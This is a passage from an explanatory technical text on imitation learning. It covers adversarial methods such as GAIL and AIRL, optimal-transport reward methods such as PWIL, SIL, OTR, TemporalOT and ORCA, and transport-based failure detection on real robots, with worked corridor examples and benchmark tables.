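the average of log D over expert data + the average of log(1 − D) over agent data.

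Suppose a pair has frequency ρ_E in the expert data and ρ_A in the agent data. It contributes ρ_E log D + ρ_A log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ_E / D = ρ_A / (1 − D), and so the best output is

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_A).

The reward is −log(1 − D), which rises with D. The agent then takes one step of reinforcement learning on this reward, using an algorithm that limits how much the action probabilities can change at once. This limit protects the policy from noise in the estimated direction of improvement. The cycle repeats with new data. If the agent matches the expert's occupancy measure, the best D is 1/2 everywhere. With an ideal discriminator, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's and expert's occupancy measures, which is zero only when the two measures are identical.

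The table applies the formula to agent A, using states only and natural logarithms.

| Cell | Expert | Agent A | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/5 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | unlimited |
| 4 | 2/6 | 0 | 1 | unlimited |

Agent A's own route earns 2 × 0.69 + 4 × 0.22, or about 2.3. Moving back and forth between cells 0 and 1 would earn about 4.2. If the agent never tries cell 3, the large reward there has no effect on its learning. The rewards it does receive then push it back from cell 2, away from the expert's destination.

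This can change if random variation in the agent's actions takes it into cell 3 for 1% of the time. D in cell 3 is then about 0.94 and the reward about 2.9, so a route that goes to cell 3 and stays there would earn about 10, which gives the agent a strong reason to go forward.

Even if the agent retreats, the retreat may not be permanent. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1 behaves like agent B. D falls to 1/4 in those cells, and cell 2 becomes attractive because the agent no longer goes there. After the next updates, the agent moves forward again and has another chance to find cell 3. The formula doesn't guarantee that it will, so adversarial imitation still depends on exploration.

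In Ho and Ermon's tests on nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. With 80 recordings of a running humanoid, it scored about 10,200, compared with 9,600 for the expert and 1,400 for behavioural cloning. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task, scoring −11 with four recordings, compared with −67 for GAIL and −4 for the expert. Training the humanoid with GAIL took 75 million time steps of practice.

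How GAIL compares with cloning depends partly on how the researchers prepared the data. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the standard test keeps only every twentieth time step of each recording, which makes imitation harder. With complete recordings, cloning is competitive with GAIL.

### A discriminator with a reward inside it

When GAIL succeeds completely, its discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. The final reward is then the same in every state and cannot train another agent. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that something useful remains. Their method, AIRL, uses

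D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's current policy gives to action a in state s. The system already knows this probability, so it only has to learn f. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). Its last term rewards unlikely actions and so keeps the agent's behaviour varied. When the agent matches the expert, D is still 1/2 everywhere, but f is then the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

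On its own, this f would merely tell the next agent to copy the expert's actions. Suppose someone rewires the corridor so that the command "right" moves the agent left. A reward for giving the command "right" would keep the agent at cell 0, whereas a reward for being in cell 4 would still lead it to the correct end. AIRL therefore splits f into two learned parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here s′ is the next state and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The h terms are a form of *reward shaping*. The total gains a state's discounted h when the agent arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves, so these terms do not change which policy is best. They can represent how promising the next state is, so that g represents what the current state is worth. Under certain conditions, g equals the expert's true reward up to a constant.

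Fu and colleagues tested g by learning it in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In one test, they disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after learning the reward. The new policy turned the body around and crawled forward. It scored 130, compared with −59 for a policy copied directly from GAIL and 316 for one trained on the true reward. In a maze with a moved wall, only the version of AIRL whose g depended on states alone reached the goal consistently.

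When the environment stayed the same, AIRL and GAIL did about equally well. Making g depend only on the state can make imitation worse. On a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL with this restriction scored 892, compared with 1,840 without it. The extra structure is therefore mainly useful for reusing the reward.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

Every run in the corridor lasts six steps, but many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another common choice, log D, is never positive. Since standard implementations give zero reward after an episode ends, the reward's sign alone affects whether the agent learns to prolong episodes or end them early.

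Kostrikov and colleagues use a three-state example to show the effect of a positive reward. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent goes back once from the second state to the first before reaching the goal. The move from the first state to the second makes up half of the moves in both runs, so it has D = 1/2 and a reward of 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so it has D = 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. The move back earns 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the agent's loop earns 2.44, even though the discriminator is ideal for these two runs.

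A negative reward encourages the agent to end the episode early. For example, a robot's episode might end when it falls. If the robot imitates a walking expert perfectly for 1,000 steps, D is 1/2 at each step and log D adds up to −693. If it falls after ten steps, the total is only −46, even if the discriminator gives each step just a 1% chance of coming from the expert. AIRL's reward can have either sign, but an untrained agent is easy to tell from the expert, so it mostly receives negative values. It may learn to end the episode before it has learned anything about the task.

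This bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 1/2, so it used no expert data, and trained a simulated one-legged hopper on the resulting constant reward. The hopper reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioural cloning because it learned not to fall. High scores on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned what the expert does.

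Their remedy is to continue every recording past its end by adding an *absorbing state*, which marks that the episode is over and repeats indefinitely, to both the expert's and the agent's data. The discriminator then learns a reward for having finished. In the three-state example, if both runs continue for a long time, D is about 1/2 in the absorbing state, which gives a reward of about 0.69. The move from the first state to the second is now relatively rarer in the expert's data, so its reward falls to 0.41. Without discounting, the direct route earns about 2.5 over the first four steps, compared with about 1.5 for the loop.

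The researchers tested this with a simulated robot arm and 600 human demonstrations, in tasks where the arm had to reach or push a block. The usual positive reward failed completely, but the version with absorbing states learned quickly. Their full method also trains on stored experience from earlier policies, which reduced the practice needed by a factor of about ten on average. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies rather than with the current policy alone. This can be corrected, but the method worked well without the correction.

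### Discriminators that learn the wrong difference

The formula for D assumes that the discriminator has access to the true frequencies. In practice it is trained on a limited number of recordings, often camera images, and can use any difference between the agent's and the expert's recordings to tell them apart. It may learn the lighting or the background, or memorise individual recordings. It then identifies the agent whatever the agent does, and the reward is low everywhere.

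Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the training labels make this worse. GAIL labels all agent data as negative, including successful attempts. Suppose every expert state shows an object held in the air. If half of the agent's states do too, D for a held object is 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. When all of them do, D falls to 1/2. The discriminator can then no longer use success to tell agent from expert, so it can improve only by finding irrelevant differences.

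Their alternative treats the expert data as successes and the agent data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture, and let L(data, label) be the average classification loss on a set of data if that label were correct. The new loss is

η × L(expert, success) + max(−β, L(agent, failure) − η × L(expert, failure)).

The subtraction uses expert data to remove the contribution of successful agent data, leaving an estimate of the loss on failures alone. The true loss cannot be negative, but a large network can make the estimate negative by memorising examples. The maximum keeps the estimate from falling more than a small tolerance β below zero. In the example with half of the states successful and η = 1/2, a held object now gets D = 1.

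Xu and Denil compared the methods on simulated tasks, with discriminators that worked from images. All of the methods learned to make a two-legged figure walk. When a robot arm had to lift an object, ordinary GAIL overfitted from the start and learned nothing. Randomly altering the images improved GAIL, but agents trained with the new loss learned faster and came close to the expert. On the harder task of stacking one cube on another, GAIL with altered images began to overfit after about 10 million steps. Agents trained with the new loss did much better but still fell short of the expert.

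They also tested the discriminators on expert recordings held back from training. GAIL's discriminator kept labelling the training recordings as successes, but it did so for fewer and fewer of the held-back ones. The discriminator trained with the new loss labelled both sets as successes throughout. This is direct evidence that memorisation caused at least part of the problem. The new loss also did better when the objects around the target had different shapes in the expert's and the agent's scenes.

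The remedy requires choosing a value for η. The discriminator labelled everything a failure when η was too low and everything a success when it was too high. Xu and Denil found by trial that 0.5 worked best on the lifting task. They kept η fixed, although it should rise as the agent improves. Choosing η by trial also requires a way to judge the resulting policies, which may be unavailable when the true reward is missing.

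### Penalties and faster rates

A more general protection is *regularisation*, which adds penalties to the game to discourage extreme rewards or abrupt changes of policy. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies two penalties together. One increases with the average squared reward over expert and agent data. The other increases as the policy moves away from a reference policy, which may come from behavioural cloning or choose actions at random.

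The effect of the reward penalty is easy to calculate in the corridor. Without it, the best reward for a cell jumps to its maximum or minimum as soon as the expert's frequency is slightly above or below the agent's. With equal weight on expert and agent data and a penalty of suitable strength, the best reward becomes

r = (ρ_E − ρ_A) / (ρ_E + ρ_A),

which equals 2D − 1 for the ideal D in GAIL. For agent A, this gives 0 in cells 0 and 1, −0.6 in cell 2 and 1 in cells 3 and 4. Small errors in the measured frequencies now cause small changes in the reward wherever either side has enough data.

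In each episode, Zhou and colleagues' algorithm computes a policy for the current reward, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It runs this policy once, then adjusts the reward slightly to separate the new run from the demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues proved that, after n episodes with m demonstrations, the remaining gap in the regularised game is on the order of 1/n + 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

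The table compares how much data is enough for a gap of ε under several guarantees. It leaves out how these amounts depend on the length and complexity of the task. MB-AIL is the method from *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*.

| Method | Expert | Gap that the guarantee limits | Demonstrations | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, logarithmic loss | Deterministic | Imitation gap | 1/ε | 0 |
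| Cloning, logarithmic loss | Any | Imitation gap | 1/ε² | 0 |
| MB-TAIL | Deterministic | Imitation gap | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| MB-AIL | Any | Imitation gap | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Dually Regularized AIL (Zhou and colleagues) | Any | Regularised gap | 1/ε | 1/ε |

Halving the regularised gap with the new algorithm requires about twice as many demonstrations and practice episodes, not four times as many. But this gap includes the penalties, so closing it does not mean that the agent earns the expert's return. Weaker penalties bring it closer to the ordinary imitation gap but make the bound larger. Foster and colleagues had already proved that reducing the ordinary gap to ε can require 1/ε² demonstrations when the expert's actions are partly random and the set of possible policies is unrestricted. The new result does not contradict this. It explains why penalties stabilise adversarial training but does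 not show that adversarial imitation needs less data to match an expert's performance.

### A test on a table-top game

Klask is a game in which two players use magnets under a board to move pegs and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) compares standard imitation methods on a robotic version costing less than $2,500, where an opponent keeps changing the situation. The policy receives twelve numbers (the positions and speeds of both pegs and the ball along two axes) and commands the speed of its peg 50 times a second.

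They published three sets of demonstrations.

| Data | Source | Time steps | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 27 minutes of play on the robot | 80,591 | 111 |
| Mirrored human | The same play reflected across the board's axes | 322,364 | 444 |
| Synthetic | A trained policy playing itself in simulation | 5,000,000 | 34,649 |

The human data is weaker because the researchers had to calculate the players' actions from changes in peg position, so a cloned policy could infer the actions almost directly from the speeds in its input. To prevent this, they set those speeds to zero during cloning. The synthetic expert was trained by reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward, and it won only 10% of its games against a recreational human player.

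Behavioural cloning on the human data produced a policy that followed the ball, but its peg drifted to the edges of the board, where the human players rarely went. When a collision pushed the peg somewhere unfamiliar, the policy could not recover. More data did not solve the problem. Sohm and colleagues trained five policies on each of four amounts of synthetic data: 80,000, 250,000, 1 million and 5 million steps. With each amount, the average result was about 0.015 goals per episode worse than the expert's, with overlapping margins of error.

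The policies did get better at predicting the expert's actions. On held-out data, they explained 44% of the variation in those actions with the smallest training set and 67% with the largest. Their play did not improve, which is consistent with compounding error, but the experiment did not separate the opponent's influence from the policy's own mistakes. All the policies also used the same small network, with two layers of 64 units, so the flat curve does not show that cloning would level off in the same way with other networks.

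The policy trained on 5 million steps also ran on the physical robot without further training. It made contact with the ball 31% less often than the expert and took longer to regain contact after losing it, which is consistent with its poor recovery in simulation.

Reinforcement learning can also start from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon suggested for GAIL. Sohm and colleagues tested this with true rewards instead of a discriminator. When the reward depended only on goals, starting from a clone reduced the share of episodes that ended with the agent's peg in its own goal from 34% to 13%, but results varied greatly between the five training runs, and only the increase in episode length was statistically clear. With a more detailed reward, starting from a clone made no detectable difference.

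GAIL trained without obvious instability but played poorly. Its agent stayed passively near the centre, and its peg ended up in the goal in 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for the clone of the human data. To examine the discriminator, the researchers took expert data, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and recorded the discriminator's *logit*, its raw output before conversion to a probability. The logit fell steadily as the distance grew (rank correlation −1.0). The discriminator had therefore learned a relevant feature, since the expert's training reward had included staying close to the ball.

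But the logit changed only from 0.00 to 0.09 over the whole range, so D stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. Under GAIL's usual formula, the reward would vary only between about 0.69 and 0.74, which might have been too small a difference for the agent to use. A preference for long episodes is a less likely explanation, because the GAIL agent's episodes lasted 104 steps and the clone's lasted 147.

The expert and the agent had different speed limits, so the experiment cannot establish that the weak signal caused the failure. The synthetic expert could command at most 0.2 metres per second in each direction, while the GAIL agent could command 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues acknowledge that the discriminator may have separated the two by the size of their actions alone, in which case the agent's position hardly mattered.

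One difficulty with this explanation is that the discriminator was right only 55% to 60% of the time, although speed would have identified almost every agent action. The researchers stopped training it whenever its accuracy on agent data exceeded 75%, which may have kept it from fully using the difference in speed. They therefore use the distance test only to show what the discriminator responds to, not to explain why the agent failed or to claim a basic limit of GAIL. A run with both speed limits set to 0.2 metres per second would remove the speed confound and keep the agent's commands within the range for which the researchers have shown that policies transfer to the physical robot.

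## Rewards from a measured distance to the demonstrations

*Optimal transport* measures how far a whole run of the agent is from a demonstration, using a distance between single states, usually one chosen by an engineer. A discriminator instead has to learn which differences between agent and expert matter, and it may learn the wrong ones.

### Moving one set of states onto another

We can think of each of the agent's T steps as a pile of earth of size 1/T at the state the agent was in, and each of the expert's steps as a hole. The holes together hold exactly as much earth as the piles contain. The *ground cost* c(x, y) is the cost of moving one unit of earth from state x to state y. A *transport plan* is a table whose entry P(t, j) is the amount of earth moved from pile t to hole j. It must empty every pile and fill every hole. The optimal plan has the lowest total cost, which measures how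 far apart the two sets of states are. If the ground cost is a true distance, this total is the Wasserstein distance.

To obtain a reward, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, charge each step for the earth that leaves it:

r(s_t) = −Σ c(s_t, e_j) · P(t, j),

where e_j is the expert's state at step j and the sum runs over all the expert's steps. The rewards in a run add up to minus the total price, so a run with a higher return lies closer to the demonstration.

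In the corridor, let the ground cost be |x − y|, the number of moves between two cells. On a line, sorting both sets of visits and pairing them from left to right gives a minimum-cost plan.

| Run | Visits, sorted | Distances to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 5/6 |
| Agent B | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 11 | 11/6 |

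Agent A is closer to the expert. If it went on to cell 3 and stayed there, its cost would fall to 2/6, even though it would never have entered cell 4. GAIL's reward for the same run initially pushed agent A back from cell 2.

### When agent and expert share no states

Early in training, an agent may not reach any state in the demonstrations. Suppose a recording shows only an expert standing in cell 4, while one agent stands in cell 0 and another in cell 3. An ideal discriminator classifies both as agents with certainty, so D is 0 and GAIL's reward is 0 for both. Another common reward, which Burnwal and colleagues derive from a different measure of divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's frequency to the agent's. This reward is minus infinity for both agents. The transport cost is 4 for the first agent and 1 for the second, so moving toward the expert still lowers it.

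The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) presents this as the main reason for using transport in imitation. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (2023) gives the same reason for choosing the Wasserstein distance. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because a neural discriminator tends to give similar outputs for similar states and so may still provide some direction.

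The advantage also depends on the ground cost. Suppose the storeroom beside cell 2 extended behind the wall as far as cell 4. Its far end would be very close to the expert's final position in a straight line, but an agent there would have to walk back through the door to reach that position. A straight-line cost would therefore reward the agent for going to the wrong side of the wall. For navigation, Zhu and colleagues suggest measuring distance along the shortest path the agent could take.

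### Finding a plan quickly

Finding the exact plan for N states on each side takes time that grows slightly faster than N³, which is slow when a run has a thousand steps and training takes thousands of runs. Many methods therefore use Sinkhorn's algorithm, which finds a close approximation. It adds a bonus for spreading each pile over several holes, then alternately rescales the rows and columns of the table until they add up to the required totals. Each pass takes time proportional to N².

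The bonus has to suit the typical size of the ground cost. If it is far too large, each pile spreads evenly over all the holes, and the reward in a cell depends only on its average distance from the expert's visits. In the corridor, this average is 14/6 for cell 0, 10/6 for cells 1 and 4, and 8/6 for cells 2 and 3. The agent would then earn the most reward by stopping in cell 2 or 3, in the middle of the expert's path.

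Another difficulty is that the plan depends on the whole run, so the same state can earn different rewards. Cell 2 has zero cost on the expert's own route, but agent A's four visits to it have a total cost of 5/6. Papagiannis and Li (2020), in *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances*, point out that this can make training harder. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that an action in a given state has a fixed reward.

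### Matching each step as it happens

A full plan is available only after the run ends. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL; Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) avoids the wait with a *greedy* plan, which moves each pile to the nearest holes that still have room as soon as the pile appears. For agent A, the first three piles stay where they are. The hole in cell 2 is full when the fourth appears, so that pile moves to cell 3, and the last two move to cell 4. Before division by six, the distances are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2, so they increase as the agent stays in cell 2.

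The greedy total here equals the optimal one, but in other cases it can be higher, because an early step may fill a hole that the optimal plan leaves for a later step. In a three-state example from the paper, the greedy plan's total is 7 and the optimal plan's is 5.

The holes need limited room. If they never filled up, agents A and B would both have a cost of zero, since the expert visited every cell they used. Dadashi and colleagues tested a version without this limit, and it performed significantly worse on three of their six simulated control tasks.

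Their ground cost is the straight-line distance between two lists of measurements, covering both state and action. They divide each measurement by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, so that quantities with large numerical values do not dominate. The reward is

r = 5 × exp(−5 T c / √d),

where c is the cost of the step and d is the number of measurements. An exact match earns 5, and the reward falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Without the scaling by standard deviation, scores dropped significantly on every task except one. The method therefore needs no discriminator, but it does need a good distance.

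Dadashi and colleagues tested PWIL with 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth time step in most tasks. They compared it with Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the adversarial method of Kostrikov and colleagues. PWIL's final score was better on four tasks, about the same on a two-legged walker, and worse on a reaching task. Discriminator-Actor-Critic needed less practice on three tasks, not counting the practice used to tune it.

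PWIL and the adversarial method differed most clearly on the simulated humanoid. With a single demonstration and 2.5 million steps of practice, PWIL scored above 7,000, while the adversarial method did poorly even after an extensive search for better settings. PWIL's reward is always positive, which favours long episodes, but that cannot account for the whole result, because a humanoid that only stands scores about 5,000.

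### Learning the ground cost

In Sinkhorn Imitation Learning (SIL), Papagiannis and Li keep the full plan but learn the ground cost with a network. The network converts each state-action pair into a list of numbers, and the cost between two pairs is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. The cost is 0 when the lists point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

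Each round has four steps.

1. The agent acts, and the system pairs each run at random with a demonstration.
2. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds a plan for each pair, which gives the rewards.
3. The network changes to increase the distance between agent and expert.
4. The policy changes to reduce it.

This is a game between two players, as in GAIL, but the network controls only the ground cost. Other methods estimate the Wasserstein distance with a critic, a kind of discriminator whose output must change gradually between nearby states.

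The table shows some of the scores, including those of a version of SIL with a fixed cosine cost. As in the PWIL tests, the demonstrations contained only every twentieth time step.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | SIL | SIL, fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 2 | 4,727 | 765 | 4,468 | 4,665 | −1,644 |
| Four-legged robot | 2 | 5,063 | 3,444 | 5,191 | 4,982 | 1,482 |
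| Humanoid | 16 | 6,303 | 496 | 4,396 | 6,380 | 505 |
| Humanoid | 32 | 6,303 | 6,253 | 1,885 | 5,593 | 335 |

SIL did well with few demonstrations, but its advantage was not consistent, and its humanoid score fell when it had more demonstrations. Papagiannis and Li tried several settings of the cost network for each experiment and reported the best, which favours SIL somewhat.

The version with a fixed cost failed on every task. PWIL shows that a fixed cost can work, but it used a different distance, reward scale and learning algorithm, so it is unclear which of these explains its success.

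One of their results also shows that a shorter distance need not mean better behaviour. With eight demonstrations of the humanoid, behavioural cloning ended closer to the expert than SIL, at 0.34 compared with 0.38 under a fixed cosine cost. But behavioural cloning scored only 1,462, while SIL averaged 4,456 with large variation. Papagiannis and Li recommend this distance for evaluating imitation when the true reward is unavailable, but here it would have ranked the worse policy higher.

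### Scoring stored experience once

The same calculation can label existing experience with rewards. Optimal Transport Reward labelling (OTR), developed by Luo and colleagues, takes stored runs without rewards, finds a transport plan between each run and a demonstration, and uses the plan to give each step a reward. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from stored data without acting, then trains a policy on the labelled runs. If there are several demonstrations, OTR compares a run with each one separately and keeps the rewards from the best match.

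Luo and colleagues tested OTR on nine standard datasets of simulated running and hopping robots. The table gives total scores over all nine. Every method in it uses the same offline learning algorithm.

| Source of the rewards | 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| OTR | 685.5 | 694.3 |
| Network trained to tell expert data from stored data | 588.5 | 618.3 |
| Lowest possible reward for every stored step, true rewards for the demonstrations | 494.9 | 575.8 |
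| True rewards throughout | 692.4 | 692.4 |

With one demonstration, OTR almost matched the true rewards. It also came close on two other groups of datasets, scoring 384 on mazes, compared with 378 for the true rewards, and 122 on a simulated hand, compared with 118. Labelling a million steps took about a minute on a graphics card, while training the policy took about twenty minutes.

These datasets made the task easier in two ways. The researchers chose the episodes with the highest true return from the same datasets as demonstrations, so the true reward helped to select the expert. The datasets also contained a lot of good behaviour, and cloning only the tenth of episodes with the highest true return scored 666. The results therefore show that transport can pick out good behaviour in a dataset that contains it, but not that OTR could help with a dataset that lacks it, like the one made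 from the runs of agents A and B.

*Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* shows that an agent still in training can also learn from runs by its earlier policies, though this loosens the bound on its distance from the expert.

### The right states in the wrong order

Suppose an agent starts at the far end of the corridor and visits cells 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. It visits each cell as often as the expert does, so the transport distance between them is zero. A transport plan does not account for the order of the steps.

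As with occupancy measures, this does no harm if the true reward depends only on the current cell. But some tasks require steps in a particular order, such as a simulated one in which a robot arm has to pick up a stick and then push a bottle with it. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the true reward in such a task depends on what the agent has already done, so no score based on separate frames can reproduce it.

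One fix is to transport pairs of successive states. The expert's pairs are (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 4), while the reversed route has (4, 4), (4, 3), (3, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 0). If the distance between two pairs is the distance between their first states plus the distance between their second states, the reversed route is now 8/5 from the expert's. But pairs record order only within a single step. A robot that circles two tables in turn, starting each loop from the same spot, produces the same pairs whichever table it circles first.

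*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TemporalOT, which changes the ground cost to compare short sequences of frames and adds a *time window* that lets a step match only expert steps from about the same time. With the original ground cost and a window of one step either way, the reversed route has a cost of 14/6, while agent A's cost remains 5/6.

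TemporalOT achieved an average success rate of 61.1% on nine tasks for a simulated robot arm, with two demonstration videos for each task. Plain transport reached 27.8% or 35.5%, depending on how heavily it discounted later rewards, and a method that adjusted the discount during training reached 35.9%. An agent trained on the true reward, which was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, succeeded in only 20.8% of attempts, so on average, rewarding partial resemblance to the demonstrations worked better than using this correct but sparse reward. On the door-locking task, however, the true reward led to 86% success and TemporalOT to 33%.

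### Demonstrations at a different speed

A time window works only if the agent and the expert move at about the same speed. The expert who paused in the corridor visited cells 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4. One agent gets stuck in cell 2 and visits 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2. Another goes straight to the end and visits 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4. If each step in cell 4 is worth 1, the stuck agent earns 0 and the direct agent earns 4. But with or without a window of one step, the transport cost is 3/8 for the stuck agent and 6/8 for the direct one, because the direct agent spends less time in cell 2 than the expert did.

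*Dynamic time warping*, an older technique from speech recognition, keeps the steps in order and allows any number of agent steps to match one expert step. This removes the penalty for moving at a different speed, but also the penalty for waiting. However long agent A stayed in cell 2, its total distance before averaging would remain 5, because the extra steps could all match the expert's visit to that cell. Huey and colleagues warn that an agent can therefore stall partway through a task.

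Their own method, ORCA, measures how well the agent has covered the demonstration in the right order. It first calculates

M(t, j) = exp(−λ c(s_t, e_j)),

which is near 1 when the agent's state at step t resembles frame j of the demonstration. The constant λ determines how quickly it falls with distance. The coverage of the first j frames by step t is then

C(t, j) = the larger of C(t − 1, j) and C(t, j − 1) × M(t, j).

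Coverage never falls over time, and a frame adds little if the agent has not covered the frames before it. For a demonstration with J frames, the reward at step t is C(t, J − 1) × M(t, J). The agent earns a high reward only if it is at the final frame now and has already passed through the others in order.

With λ = 1 and the paused demonstration, the reward is about 0.05 in cell 2, 0.37 on reaching cell 3 and 1 in cell 4. Over eight steps, the stuck agent collects about 0.3 and the direct agent about 4.4. Arriving in cell 2 once covers all four frames of the pause, so the agent gains nothing by copying the pause. With the original demonstration, the reversed route earns at most 0.0004 at any step.

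Huey and colleagues tested this on ten simulated arm tasks with one video each. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. Each score is the agent's return divided by the expert's, where return is the number of time steps spent in a successful state.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 |
| Plain transport | 0.04 |
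| TemporalOT | 0.11 |
| Counting frames reached within a fixed distance | 0.16 |
| ORCA | 0.50 |

The simple counting rule beat TemporalOT, so following the sequence mattered more here than computing an optimal plan. ORCA averaged half of the expert's return, but a version of it outscored the expert on two tasks. This is possible because an agent that finishes sooner spends more time in a successful state.

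ORCA can reward an agent for skipping early frames of the video. In the task with the stick and the bottle, an agent trained with ORCA alone pushed the bottle with its hand instead of the stick. Its arm started close to the stick, which gave it partial credit for the early frames, and skipping them let it reach the later ones sooner. Huey and colleagues reduced this problem by training with TemporalOT first, which raised the average score from 0.33 to 0.57 with videos at normal speed. But on four tasks in which an unstable humanoid had to move its arms, TemporalOT almost always failed, and ORCA did better on average without that first stage. ORCA also fails if the video contains a position that the agent cannot reach.

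Zhu and colleagues describe another fix, which changes how states are compared. The method pairs the agent's current state with its state a few steps later and compares this pair with the corresponding one from the expert, using features that reflect where each is heading. Two robots passing the same point in opposite directions would then no longer match.

### Comparing camera images

The ground cost is hardest to choose when the states are camera images. A slight shift of the camera changes almost every pixel, so researchers usually pass each image through an *encoder*, a network that converts it into a shorter list of numbers. TemporalOT and ORCA use ResNet50, a pretrained image network, and compare the lists by the cosine of the angle between them. The encoder stays fixed while the robot learns.

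An encoder trained for other purposes may not respond to what matters in the task. When ORCA agents failed, they often followed the general motion of the video but did not line up the gripper with the object. Huey and colleagues suspect that the distance depended more on the large, moving arm than on such details. Suppose that moving the arm as in the video reduces the distance by 0.20, and moving the object reduces it by another 0.01. An agent can then gain 95% of the improvement by copying the arm's motion without moving the object. When the task was to push a small object, every method Huey and colleagues compared scored 0.07 or less. They did not test whether a different encoder would solve the problem.

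The encoder can also learn from the demonstrations themselves. For a simulated hand that had to open a door, Dadashi and colleagues trained an encoder on videos of 25 human demonstrations. The training matched frames from different videos, so images from the same stage of the task received similar lists. PWIL used the distance between these lists as its ground cost, and the comparison used no recorded actions. It learned to open the door consistently after 1.5 million steps, although the door's position changed each time.

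If the agent has a different body or different sensors, there may be no sensible distance between its states and the expert's. *Gromov–Wasserstein* transport compares the distances among the expert's states with the distances among the agent's. It seeks a plan that matches states close together for the expert with states close together for the agent. But it cannot distinguish a layout from its mirror image. An agent that spent 2/6 of its time in cell 0 and 1/6 in each other cell would match the corridor expert perfectly, despite favouring the wrong end.

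### Real robots and failure detection

The experiments with PWIL, SIL, OTR, TemporalOT and ORCA all took place in simulation. Recent work on physical robots has instead used the same distance to detect when a policy is going wrong.

In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a system in which several robots work by themselves and call a person only when they need help. Its failure detector, FLOAT, compares the current run with every demonstration and takes the smallest transport cost. FLOAT processes the images with the policy's own encoder, which builds on DINOv2, another pretrained network. If the cost exceeds a threshold, the robot asks for help. The system sets the threshold from the costs of earlier successful runs and adjusts it after missed failures and false alarms.

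The researchers tested the failure detector, FLOAT, on a robot arm that poured marbles, hung up a mug, put a mango in a drawer and folded a towel. Each task had 50 human demonstrations. In each stage of testing, the robot made 30 runs to set the warning threshold and another 30 to test it. FLOAT reached an average accuracy of nearly 95%, where accuracy is the mean of the share of failed runs in which it gave a warning and the share of successful runs in which it gave none. This was more than 20% better than the best earlier detector, which checks for inconsistencies between the policy's successive predictions of its own actions.

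The distance also helps the robot recover. After a warning, the robot moves back to the latest point in the run where the cost was at most a fifth of its current value. A person restores the scene and takes over, and the correction becomes new training data. Yu and colleagues report that, over several rounds, the whole system raised the success rate more than fourfold and more than halved human intervention compared with earlier systems of this kind.

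In *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) used FLOAT during a robot's training to decide when to call a slower AI system that could look at the scene and suggest a correction. They set the threshold for these calls from the demonstrations alone, at the 95th percentile of each demonstration's distance from the others. After eight minutes of training, the robot inserted a USB plug in all ten test attempts. It learned to hang a decorative knot on a hook after fifty minutes. In the USB task, FLOAT triggered no more calls for guidance after about 45 runs.

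The reward in these experiments came from a classifier that recognised success, not from the transport distance. The AI system also limited where the robot could explore, so the results do not show how much FLOAT contributed.

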